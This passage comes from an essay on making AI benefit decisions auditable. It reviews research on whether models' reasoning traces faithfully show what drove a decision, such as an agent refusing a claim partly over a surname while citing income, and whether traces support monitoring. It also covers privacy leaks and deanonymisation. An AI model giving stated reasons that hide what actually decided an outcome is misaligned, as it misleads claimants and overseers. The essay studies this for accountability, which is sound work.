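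Some faithfulness tests penalise a model for explaining an answer it could reach without written reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to solve 100 school maths problems with and without written reasoning. The reasoning counted as unfaithful if the answer was the same both ways, even when the model could do the sum in one step. Claude's faithfulness score was 27% with one attempt per problem and 89% with five, although the software ran each attempt in the same way. Extra attempts should make an average more precise but shouldn't triple it, so the score probably reflects something other than faithfulness.

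*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier text that each reasoning step logically requires with the earlier text that the model's predictions depend on. It treats dependence on text that the step doesn't need as unfaithful. In maths and in questions that combine several facts, such unfaithfulness went with greater uncertainty about the answer but had little consistent connection with whether the answer was right. Showing that a city's agent is right 98% of the time would therefore not show that its reasons are reliable. If the pattern holds for benefit claims, the reasons would deserve the most suspicion in close cases, which people are also likely to appeal.

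### Why traces are still useful evidence

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that complete faithfulness is the wrong standard for reasoning traces. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR compares a trace to a scratchpad that helps a model with work requiring memory or planning. A person's scratch paper does not record every thought, but if they needed it for a long calculation, it will show much of that calculation.

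This argument is strongest for hard tasks. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so hint experiments test the case where a trace is least necessary. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Emmons and co-authors that separates traces that rationalise an answer from traces that a model needs to compute one. The results for DeepSeek-R1 on hard science questions fit this distinction. Karvonen and Marks similarly say of their own study that a model can easily produce a plausible justification when screening CVs, and that a trace may be more accurate when the task requires steps.

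Claim 48,213 involves both kinds of work. Averaging three payslips, one of which includes a €900 back payment, takes several steps, so the trace is likely to show how the agent handled that payment. But the agent can form an impression of the household from a name and an address without writing anything down.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how hint experiments are scored. It argues that reasoning that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, because a model's internal computation should not be expected to translate neatly into a step-by-step story. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that Turpin and co-authors refuted only the naive view that the question affects the answer solely through the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount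 of unfaithfulness dangerous.

The objection is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it does not help a claimant much. If she would have been approved under a different name, she needs to know that for her appeal, and a trace that omits it is inadequate for her purposes.

Even an incomplete trace can provide evidence that a decision was flawed. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. Influences that lead a model astray may therefore appear in its trace more often than average. If an agent's trace contained "the surname suggests a recent arrival, so the documents are probably unreliable", a tribunal would have good reason to investigate, even though the sentence alone would not prove that the surname changed the outcome. The tribunal would learn little from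 the absence of such a sentence, given the 63 silent flips in the hiring study.

Some faults are visible to anyone who reads the trace. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction. If the agent calculated an average of €2,310 and then gave income above €2,400 as its reason for refusing the claim, the claimant could point to the contradiction without access to the model.

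### A counterfactual test on claim 48,213

To find out what moved the decision, an auditor can replay the claim with one fact changed at a time, letting the model make fresh random choices in each run. She runs the original claim 50 times to learn how often the agent refuses it. Then she runs it 50 times with the income lowered, and 50 times with the original income but a different name. The results might look like this (all are invented):

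| Version of the claim | Refusals in 50 runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original: average income of €2,610 | 48 | 96% |
| Income lowered to €2,310 | 3 | 6% |
| Only the name changed | 47 | 94% |

Lowering the income reduced the refusal rate by 90 percentage points, and changing the name reduced it by 2. The stated reason, "income above the limit", passes this test because lowering the income had a large effect in the expected direction. A rationale citing "incomplete documents" would have failed, since the documents were equally complete in all three versions.

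With 50 runs of each version, the measured effect of the name has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as any that Arcuschin and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, the auditor would need about 900 runs of each version.

A name is also unlikely to change the outcome of a clear case, so the auditor should repeat the test close to the limit. Suppose that with an income of €2,410, the agent refuses 31 of 50 runs under the original name and 18 of 50 under the other. The gap is 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19. At €2,610, the agent would almost certainly have refused the claimant under either name, so the stated reason still fits her case. But the agent treats people near the limit differently according to their names, so the 31 refusal letters would be incomplete if they gave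 only income as the reason.

To find out how widespread this is, the auditor can take 2,500 past claims, change the name in each and compare the two decisions. Suppose the decisions differ for 160 claims, with 45 approved only under the original name and 115 only under the new one. If names didn't matter, there would be about 80 of each. Changing the names adds a net 70 approvals, or 2.8% of the claims, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

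The auditor has to make each change in every document where the detail appears. If she lowers the income on the payslips but leaves the old figure on the application form, the agent may refuse because the documents conflict, and the test will understate the effect of income. Similarly, she has to change a name on the form, the payslips and the register extract.

Changing only the name also leaves indirect signals of ethnicity in place. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that postcodes, occupations and education are often correlated with race or gender, so changing only the protected attribute may describe a person who hardly exists in the real population. The paper instead matches real applicants from different groups who have similar finances, though it does not claim that this reveals causes. If the city's auditor found that names had no effect, the system could still discriminate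 by ethnicity through the postcode. She would have to vary the postcode as well, and she would still miss any factor she did not think to test.

The test also measures how the agent tends to behave, not what happened in the single run at 10:32 on 14 April. Two of the 50 original runs ended in approval, and nobody can say which detail would have changed the outcome of the real one. The test doesn't show how the agent used the income either. The table would look the same if the agent had applied a limit of €2,500 by mistake or miscounted the back pay. The claimant still needs the payslips and the trace to find such an error.

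To get the test done at all, she would probably have to ask a tribunal or the public auditor to order it.

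## What distorts recorded reasoning and what can make it more faithful

People may record different reasons in a log when they know the public will read it. Economists have measured this effect on the committee that sets interest rates in the United States. Their findings apply fairly directly to the city's officers, who would write notes on the refusals they review, but only by analogy to the agent, because software has no career to protect.

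### A committee discovers its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed nobody kept the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later did the same for new ones.

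Researchers can therefore compare meetings that members thought were private with meetings they knew the public would eventually read about. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether publication made committee members more reluctant to disagree. At each meeting between 1989 and 1997, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others gave their views and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after adjusting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. In the same statistical model, the release of the transcripts had no effect on the votes, which are a useful comparison because the Fed had always published them.

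The raw numbers are small. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, counted the disagreements among voting members and left out 1993, the year of the change:

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voted against the proposal | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |
| Disagreed aloud but voted in favour | 27 | 16 |

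Dissenting votes fell even more steeply than spoken dissent, although publishing the transcripts should not have affected how members voted. Something else, such as changes in the economy or in the committee's membership, probably explains part of both declines. Meade and Stasavage's model adjusts for some of these influences, but the counts do not.

The official votes understated how much members disagreed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that 11.8% of voting members' statements on the interest rate between 1989 and 1997 opposed Greenspan's proposal, compared with 7.5% of official votes. Among members without a vote, 19.3% of statements opposed it. Meade originally reported 28% and 34% for the two groups, but later corrected the figures.

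### What publication added

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and drawbacks of transparency. They used software to count words, questions and numbers in the transcripts and to work out which topics each member discussed. They also separated the first part of the meeting, when members present a view of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing, from the second, when they respond to the chairman's proposal.

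In the second part, the average member spoke 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The use of numbers rose by 53% in the first part and 45% in the second. Members seem to have read out longer, better-researched statements and argued with one another less.

These averages could mislead, because the economy also changed and Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who attended the same meetings. A newcomer has more of a reputation to build than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, so publication should affect the newcomer more. They measured how the gap between two such members changed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

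In the prepared discussion, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about 48% relative to veterans', and they covered a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they made 34% fewer statements, asked 52% fewer questions and kept to fewer topics. Their estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by 3.5%. This last result is fragile because it lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics instead of 40, and the hand-coded record of spoken dissent showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

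To compare the gain from better preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics a member raised came up later in other people's remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain was probably at least as large as the loss, but they do not claim that monetary policy improved. Their method detects whether colleagues took up a subject and cannot establish whether the newcomer was right about it.

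Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, used records from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. In their model, publication reduced dissent on average but raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, with gains in recessions outweighing losses in booms. The improvement came mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings towards high or low rates to appear competent and unbiased. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that some members are experts who always know the true state of the economy, but it is a good reason not to treat a drop in dissent as proof that decisions got worse.

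### Debate that moves off the record

Members who want to speak freely can also do so somewhere else. Greenspan predicted that publication would lead members to talk privately and settle their positions before the meetings. Swank and colleagues found some evidence that this happened. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, said that the governors questioned one another in earnest at a gathering the day before each meeting, while the meeting itself consisted of prepackaged presentations. Governors disagreed aloud with Greenspan 17 times in the four years before 1993 and five times in the four years after.

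Swank and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. It probably does not explain the changes Hansen and colleagues found, because those results became stronger when they left out the governors, who had the easiest access to Greenspan.

A sealed log would not solve this problem. If two of the city's officers discuss a borderline refusal in the corridor and then write down a sentence they agree on, the log will contain that sentence unaltered, but not their doubts.

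Hansen and colleagues favour publishing prepared statements and protecting discussions where people try out ideas. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee used to debate freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. The city could similarly publish an officer's final reasons but not the working notes. If it sealed the notes for a tribunal, officers would write more cautiously than if nobody could ever read them, but probably less cautiously than if their neighbours could read them.

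### Reasons that only experts can judge

In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a harm that could arise even if nobody feared for their career. Experts often act on reasons that only people with similar training can recognise. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may make up reasons the public will accept, or limit themselves to actions they can justify in terms the public understands. Either way, the public loses some of the benefit of their expertise. Transparency also guards against bias and corruption, so Nguyen argues that people have to weigh this protection against the loss, not that they should abolish transparency.

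Suppose an officer with 20 years' experience suspects that a payslip is forged but cannot say what is wrong with it. If she has to publish a reason, she may write "documents incomplete", which is false, or approve a claim she believes is fraudulent.

One reply is that a public office should not refuse a benefit on grounds that nobody can state. The claimant can't contest an unspoken suspicion, and what feels like experience may be prejudice. The officer can still use her hunch by asking the employer to confirm the payslip, which would give her a reason anyone could check. This reply works well for payslips, where the hunch leads to a fact, but less well for decisions such as whether a child is safe at home, where an experienced person's judgement may be the best evidence. For these, the city could give the full reasons to a tribunal with specialist members instead of publishing them.

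### Training pressure on traces

Training can also shape a language model's reasoning trace to suit its readers. Training a model on how its trace reads can change the text without changing the model's behavior. For this reason, OpenAI researchers warned developers in 2025 against putting strong training pressure directly on traces. Such training is not always harmful, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) points to research on when it makes traces more or less useful for monitoring.

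A city that buys a model therefore needs to know what content, if any, the provider rewarded in the model's reasoning traces during training. If training penalised prejudiced wording, a trace with no sign of prejudice is weaker evidence that the model reasoned without prejudice.

### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

*Counterfactual simulation training* turns the hint experiments described earlier into a training method. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. The method works in rounds:

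1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and answers the same question without it.
2. A second model, called the simulator, reads the trace from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the trace counts as unfaithful. The first model then rewrites it to acknowledge the cue, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
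4. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

In the benefit case, the cue might be the claimant's name. Suppose the agent refuses her claim but would approve it under another name. If the trace mentions only her income, the simulator will wrongly predict a refusal under the other name too, so the model has to rewrite the trace.

A model could pass a crude version of this test by blaming the cue every time. Hase and Potts therefore use a score that also counts false alarms:

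score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 60% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 73%. One that flags every answer scores zero.

Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 35 points on planted cues. Hase and Potts also had a language model write more general variations, for example by reversing a question or changing its subject. On these, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to what training would achieve in a benefit office, where nobody has planted the factor that matters. The improvement also did not extend to cues that count against an answer. Benefit files contain many of these, such as a payslip without the employer's stamp, which counts against approval.

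The method is not designed to stop the model from relying on the cue. After successful training, the agent might still refuse the claimant partly because of her surname, but write that it did so. That record would give the tribunal much better evidence, but the decision would be just as unfair.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that developers can close a gap between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour by changing either one to match the other. If the agent's letters cite income when the postcode decided the case, changing the description would produce letters that mention the postcode, while changing the behaviour would produce an agent that decides on income. The city should want the agent to decide on income, but it may need the more accurate letters to find out that it has a problem. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training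 for consistency made models more inclined to agree with their users, so developers cannot safely assume that either kind of training is harmless.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues do not ask another model to judge the trace. They treat faithfulness as a question of how information travels from the prompt (P) through the reasoning trace (C) to the answer (A). For claim 48,213, these are the application, the agent's written reasoning and the refusal. A faithful trace has to meet three conditions:

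- **Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low.** H measures uncertainty, so someone who has read only the trace should be able to predict the refusal.
- **Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.** I measures how much the application would add to that reader's prediction. If the surname affected the decision but does not appear in the trace, it would add something.
- **Necessity: A depends causally on C.** Changing the trace should change the decision.

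"Completeness" here refers to what a single trace leaves out, not to whether the log contains every decision. A trace can meet one condition and fail another. For example, "The income is €2,610, so I refuse" is sufficient because it states the outcome, but unnecessary if the agent would have refused without writing it.

During ordinary training, a model can learn to take its answer directly from the prompt and bypass the trace. Jia and colleagues tested four ways to discourage this. The first blocks the direct route from prompt to answer while the software calculates how to adjust the model. The second leaves that calculation unchanged but stops training from strengthening the direct route. The third lets only the tokens in the trace shape the adjustment. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during training to make the model less sensitive to it.

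All four leave the reward unchanged. The model still earns it for a correct answer, and no grader reads the trace, which avoids the risk of training the model to write traces that satisfy a reader.

The experiments covered arithmetic with hints, code repair, and ordinary maths problems to which the researchers later added wrong hints. The new methods made shortcuts more visible in the traces, and in some settings the models followed fewer wrong hints. But the models had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the restrictions apply only during training, so when the finished model handles a real claim, its answer can again draw directly on the application.

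Measuring the improvement was also difficult. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, other language models judged that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. One of the paper's measures of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. One of its measures of completeness became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer, which is common in trained models. For these reasons, Jia and colleagues rely mainly on other measures. A provider's claim that its model "passed a faithfulness test" therefore means very little unless the provider names the test.

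### Letting a program apply the rule

The city could avoid much of this uncertainty if, as suggested earlier, the model only copied figures into a form and a short program applied the rule. Lyu and co-authors tested a similar arrangement in 2023. Their model translated each question into a formal language such as Python, and ordinary software worked out the answer. This method was more accurate than normal written reasoning on nine of ten sets of test questions.

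Suppose that rule 7 ignores back pay. The program for a household of three would be:

average income = (total pay − back pay) ÷ 3

refuse the claim if average income > €2,400

The three payslips add up to €7,830, including the €900 of back pay. The language model might fill in the form in either of two ways (all values are invented):

| | Back pay missed | Back pay recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay | €7,830 | €7,830 |
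| Back pay | €0 | €900 |
| Average income | €2,610 | €2,310 |
| Outcome | Refused | Approved |

If the program refuses the claim, income is the real reason, because the program tests only income and never receives the claimant's name, postcode or writing style. The claimant can repeat the calculation by hand.

The step that extracted the figures is now in doubt. The program cannot determine whether the model entered €0 because it misread the payslip or because it treats irregular payments less generously when the applicant has a foreign name. So the name could still affect the outcome through the figure entered on the form, and the letter would still give only income as the reason.

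But extraction is easier to check than a whole decision. An auditor can change the name on the documents and see whether the entries on the form change. The form should also show where each figure came from, for instance "payslip 2, line 4", so that the claimant can compare the entries with her payslips.

Small error rates add up. If the form has five entries and the model gets each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, all five will be right in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of claims. In a year of 100,000 claims, about 4,900 forms would contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would not change the outcome, but mistakes in claims near the limit could.

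The arrangement also needs a rule that a program can apply. If the model marks on a form whether the documents are "credible" and the program refuses every claim marked "no", the model is still making the decision. The city would be better off sending those claims to an officer than presenting the program's output as an explanation.

### Recording evidence and actions

An operator can also leave out explanations and record only what the agent read and did, as Agent Flight Recorder does. The gateway records events as they happen, so the agent's choice of words does not affect the record.

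This kind of record can refute a stated reason. If the log shows that the agent opened only one of the three payslips, the agent cannot have averaged all three, even if the letter gives that as the reason. If all three were opened, the log shows that the agent had the figures but not that it used them, since it might have refused because of the postcode on the same page.

The Fed's votes were public, accurate and easy to count, but they left out more than a third of the disagreement that voting members expressed aloud.

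### Reading the model's internal calculations

Researchers can also look for the reason inside the model by drawing an attribution graph, a map of the internal steps that contributed to one answer. They replace parts of the model with a substitute whose components are easier to interpret. For example, one component might respond to place names. They trace which components influence which others, then suppress some of them in the original model to check whether the answer changes as expected from the map.

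In 2025, Lindsey and co-authors used this method to find the mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers and how it said it did. A graph for claim 48,213 could in principle show a path, absent from the trace, from the claimant's surname to the refusal. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting a graph for even a short prompt can take a researcher hours, and a benefit application with three payslips is much longer. The substitute may also work differently from the original model, which is why the suppression experiments matter.

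A cheaper measurement shows only where the influence comes from. Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of each token, then add up the results:

direct dependence = sensitivity to the prompt ÷ sensitivity to the prompt, trace and answer together

If the values for claim 48,213 were 60 for the application, 30 for the trace and 10 for the answer, direct dependence would be 60%. An auditor would learn that the refusal depended more on the application than on the written reasoning, but not whether the income or the surname mattered. Jia and colleagues also warn that the measurement captures only small changes.

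Treating a reading of this kind as the official reason for a decision would be unwise, because the methods are changing quickly and a result that looks convincing in 2026 may turn out to be wrong by the time of an appeal. The log should instead keep the inputs, every token the model wrote and a hash of the weights. Someone must also keep the weights themselves, so that researchers can repeat the analysis with better tools.

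### How an entry should label its rationale

Entry 48,213 currently gives the reason "Income above the limit" but doesn't record where that reason came from. A reader can't tell whether the agent wrote it before or after deciding, whether a second model summarised a longer trace, or whether anyone has tested it. The same words would deserve much more trust if a program had applied the rule.

No standard for such labels exists in the drafts described earlier, but the city could add one with a few fields. For claim 48,213 it might look like this (all values are invented):

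| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Author | Benefit agent 3.2, the model that made the decision |
| Written | After the outcome, in the same run |
| Form | Short reason; full trace sealed separately |
| Role in the decision | Unknown; no program applied the rule |
| Training on traces | Provider has not disclosed |
| Test of this claim | None |
| Test of this version | Names changed in 2,500 past claims; net effect of 2.8% on approvals |
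| Tester and date | Public auditor, 3 March 2026 |

The time a reason was written shows whether it could have influenced the decision. If a second model wrote the reason, the label should name that model and record whether it was given the trace or only the outcome.

When an officer writes the reason, the label should also include who the officer expected to read it, so that people can interpret a private note differently from a sentence drafted for publication. Historians can better interpret the Fed's transcripts from before and after 1993 because they know when members learned that the public would read them.

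A test result should include the size of the test and what it measured, not just the word "passed". The 50 runs of each version of claim 48,213 were too few to rule out a small effect of the name. The label should also distinguish tests of a single claim from tests of a model version. The auditor's test of 2,500 claims shows that version 3.2 treats some names differently, but not that it did so in claim 48,213. Once the city installs version 3.3, that result no longer describes the agent in use.

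Most labels would have to be marked "none" under the test of the individual claim, because three sets of 50 runs for every decision would mean 15 million runs a year. The city could instead test a random sample and every case that goes to appeal. Testing 400 claims this way would take 60,000 runs. The tester would add each result in a new entry, just as the city would add a correction.

The operator benefits from flattering labels, so an outside body should sign the test results, and the default label should be "untested". A refusal letter could then include this statement for the claimant: "The software that made this decision also wrote this reason. Nobody has tested whether this is the real reason."

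## What a permanent public log reveals about people

A well-documented entry for claim 48,213 contains the claimant's income, employer, district and household size, and shows that she asked for help with the rent. It also contains data about people who never applied. The register extract lists the two people who live with her. If she attached a bank statement, it may show maintenance payments from a former husband. A doctor's letter explaining why she worked fewer hours would name the doctor and a diagnosis. The approval field identifies the officer who reviewed the refusal, and a year of these fields would show how fast each officer works, which is one reason staff resist record-keeping.

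The claimant knows the city has a file on her, but her former husband probably doesn't know he is in it, so he is unlikely to ask the city to remove his name.

### Private data in reasoning traces

The city could leave names out of the structured fields fairly easily. The reasoning trace is harder because it is free text, and models tend to repeat whatever data they are working with. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with 26 fields, such as name, age and health conditions, and asked whether a given field should be shared in a given situation, such as booking a restaurant table. The prompt told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real data. Across eight reasoning models, between 19% and 78% of traces still contained at least one private item. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in about 5% of its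 traces.

In a labelled sample of these leaks, about three quarters were simple recollection. For example, when asked about the user's age, the model wrote the age down. When three models had to write 1,050 tokens of reasoning instead of 175, their answers revealed less private data, but their reasoning traces contained it about 12 percentage points more often.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average leakage rate for personal data rose from 52.3% to 86.3% when the prompt demanded step-by-step reasoning. The prompts asked for the data outright, so these figures show how poorly a policy against repeating personal data holds up, not how often such data would appear unprompted. But the paper treats anyone who later gains access to stored traces or logs as a possible attacker, and a public log would give everyone that access.

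The test closest to the city's situation is in Otroshi Shahreza's *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), which includes a municipal social service among its five settings. Otroshi Shahreza gave models the invented records of three people and a rule that the logged-in person may see only her own. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained someone else's data in the reasoning but not in the answer. A city that checked only its letters would miss all of these leaks. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

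Training protects privacy better than instructions do. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained small models to follow instructions about the format and style of their reasoning traces. None of the training examples concerned privacy, yet scores on two privacy tests rose by about 22 points on average. Some models became worse at their tasks.

The city could also redact the traces. When Green and colleagues replaced private items in a trace before the model wrote its answer, the answers became about 3 points more private and about 8 points less useful. The city can avoid that loss by letting the agent decide with the full trace and redacting only a public copy afterwards. The redacted copy will have a different hash from the original, so the city has to seal both. It also needs software that finds every private item. Ahrend and colleagues compared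 four kinds of detector and found that none was best for all models.

### Why removing names is not enough

A few ordinary facts can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results. Postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population, and four points in time and space single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records.

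Suppose the city publishes only the week, district, household size, outcome and reason for each decision. Its 100,000 claims a year come to about 1,920 a week. If 15% are from households of three, that leaves 288. With 20 districts of equal size, about 14 of these come from the claimant's district, and if the city refuses one claim in five, about three of the 14 are refusals (the percentages and districts are invented). A neighbour who knows that the family of three next door received a refusal that week can narrow their entry down to about three. If all three give the reason "income above the limit", he learns that the family's income is over €2,400 without knowing which entry is theirs.

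Entries can also identify people when combined. Benefit claims usually come up for renewal, so the same household may appear in the log every year. It might have two members in 2024, three in 2025 and a new address in 2026. Few households share that history, so anyone who knows when the family had a baby and when it moved can find its entries. Giving each household a code makes its entries easy to link, but even without one, a reader can try to match them by income and household size. Each new entry adds detail to the earlier ones, which the city cannot withdraw.

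People can now also be identified from free text. The AI company Anthropic published interviews in which an AI system asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues picked the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and gave profiles of them to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names right and two wrong. By that count, it correctly identified 27% of the 33, or at least 7% of all 125. The researchers could not fully confirm the matches because nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities. Running the agent in their experiments cost $1 to $4 per profile.

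Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 published interviews, most of them with people who are not scientists, and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. Scientists are probably easier to find because they describe projects they have also published. To measure the risk when the correct identities are known, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The best models identified the person in about 48% of them. In a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least one model could still identify 85.3% after names, places and organisations were masked. Replacing details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but a log meant to serve as evidence cannot contain false details.

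The people behind these artificial interviews had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so a web search would find fewer benefit claimants. But neighbours, employers and former partners don't need a web search, because they know facts about the claimant that a search wouldn't find.

### Why a hash may not hide a person

The city might replace the claimant's identity number with a hash of it. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, an attacker can recover a nine-digit number by hashing all billion possible values and finding the one whose hash appears in the log.

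How long this takes depends on the software. The hash-chained version of Agent Flight Recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues timed needs 48.2 microseconds per event on an ordinary computer. At that rate:

1,000,000,000 × 48.2 microseconds = 48,200 seconds ≈ 13.4 hours

This rate is slow for such a search because the recorder is a Python prototype that does other work on each event. At a billion hashes a second, which a single modern graphics card can exceed, the search takes one second. The attacker can then use the same list of hashes for every person in the log.

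New York City's taxi data failed in this way in 2014. The city's taxi authority had answered a freedom-of-information request by releasing records of about 173 million trips made in 2013. It had replaced the drivers' licence numbers and the taxis' own numbers with plain hashes. Licence numbers had either six digits or seven digits beginning with a 5, which allows about two million possibilities. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, hashed every possible number and recovered the originals within about two hours. Anyone could then follow a driver through the year and add up the fares. Anthony Tockar, a data scientist, later identified passengers using press photographs of celebrities getting into taxis with visible numbers. He looked up each trip by taxi and time to find the destination and the fare.

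The authority had used MD5, an old hash function with known flaws, but SHA-256 would have failed just as badly. Pandurangan's attack relied on the short list of possible inputs, not on any flaw in the function.

The remedy is a commitment like the one that would bind the city to its instructions. Hashing the number together with a secret random value makes guessing hopeless for as long as the value stays secret. The damage from a leak depends on how the city uses these values:

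| Method | Can readers link one person's entries? | What a leak of the secret exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes | There is no secret, and one search identifies everyone |
| One secret value for the whole log | Yes, because the same number always gives the same hash | Everyone, after one search |
| New secret value for each entry | No | One entry for each value that leaks, with a separate search for each |

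The last method is the best, but it also fails if an attacker steals the database that holds all the values. The attacker could then search a billion numbers for each of 100,000 entries, which takes 10¹⁴ hashes, or about 28 hours at a billion a second. The city couldn't replace the hashes, because they are permanent, so a theft in 2036 would expose the claimants of 2026.

Hashes of whole entries have the same weakness. In the toy Merkle tree described earlier, the claimant's inclusion proof began with 09, the hash of entry 48,214, which concerns somebody else. If the city hashes entries without adding a random value to each, she can guess that entry's contents and test each guess against the hash. Most entries contain too many unknown details for this to work. But if the entry belongs to a friend who applied with her that morning and told her everything except his income, she could find his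 income by testing likely figures.

Bindschaedler and colleagues hash each event's contents directly and describe no secret random value. They say that a reader who receives only the sealed record and its proof learns nothing about the event's contents. That is true when the contents are long and unpredictable, but not for an event such as "look up the household of person N", where only the nine-digit number is unknown.

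### Rectification and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, under certain conditions, to have their data erased. It also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. If the contents of entry 48,213 are readable in a log that nobody can edit, the city cannot correct them, erase them or stop keeping them once they are no longer needed.

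The right to erasure has exceptions, including data that an authority needs for a legal duty, a public task or legal claims. The city could therefore refuse to delete the claimant's file while she can still appeal. But these exceptions cover only what is necessary, and it is hard to see why the city would need to publish her income permanently.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has addressed this conflict for blockchains in Guidelines 02/2025, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, according to its page for the guidelines. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the April 2025 draft.

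*El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices*, from the Spanish legal publisher El Derecho, is the most detailed of the published summaries of the European Data Protection Board's guidelines. The Board advises organisations to keep readable personal data in their ordinary systems and record only a cryptographic proof on the chain, such as a commitment or a hash made with a secret key. People keep all their rights whatever technology an organisation chooses. To honour a request for erasure, the organisation can delete the data it holds elsewhere or destroy the decryption keys, so that outsiders can no longer connect the record on the chain with anyone. Encryption alone is therefore not enough, because encrypted data can be recovered as long as somebody has a key. Organisations must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before they start.

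Some critics complained during the consultation that the Board was banning public blockchains. In its report on the replies, EDPB (2026) set this claim aside as unrelated to the substance of the guidelines, but defended its preference for permissioned blockchains, which only approved participants can run, on the grounds that they make it easier to say who is responsible for what. That preference conflicts with the main argument for anchoring on a public blockchain, which is that no approved group controls it. For a decision log, the conflict is fairly mild if the city publishes only a Merkle root, because an outsider can't learn anything about any one claimant from a single hash over thousands of commitments.

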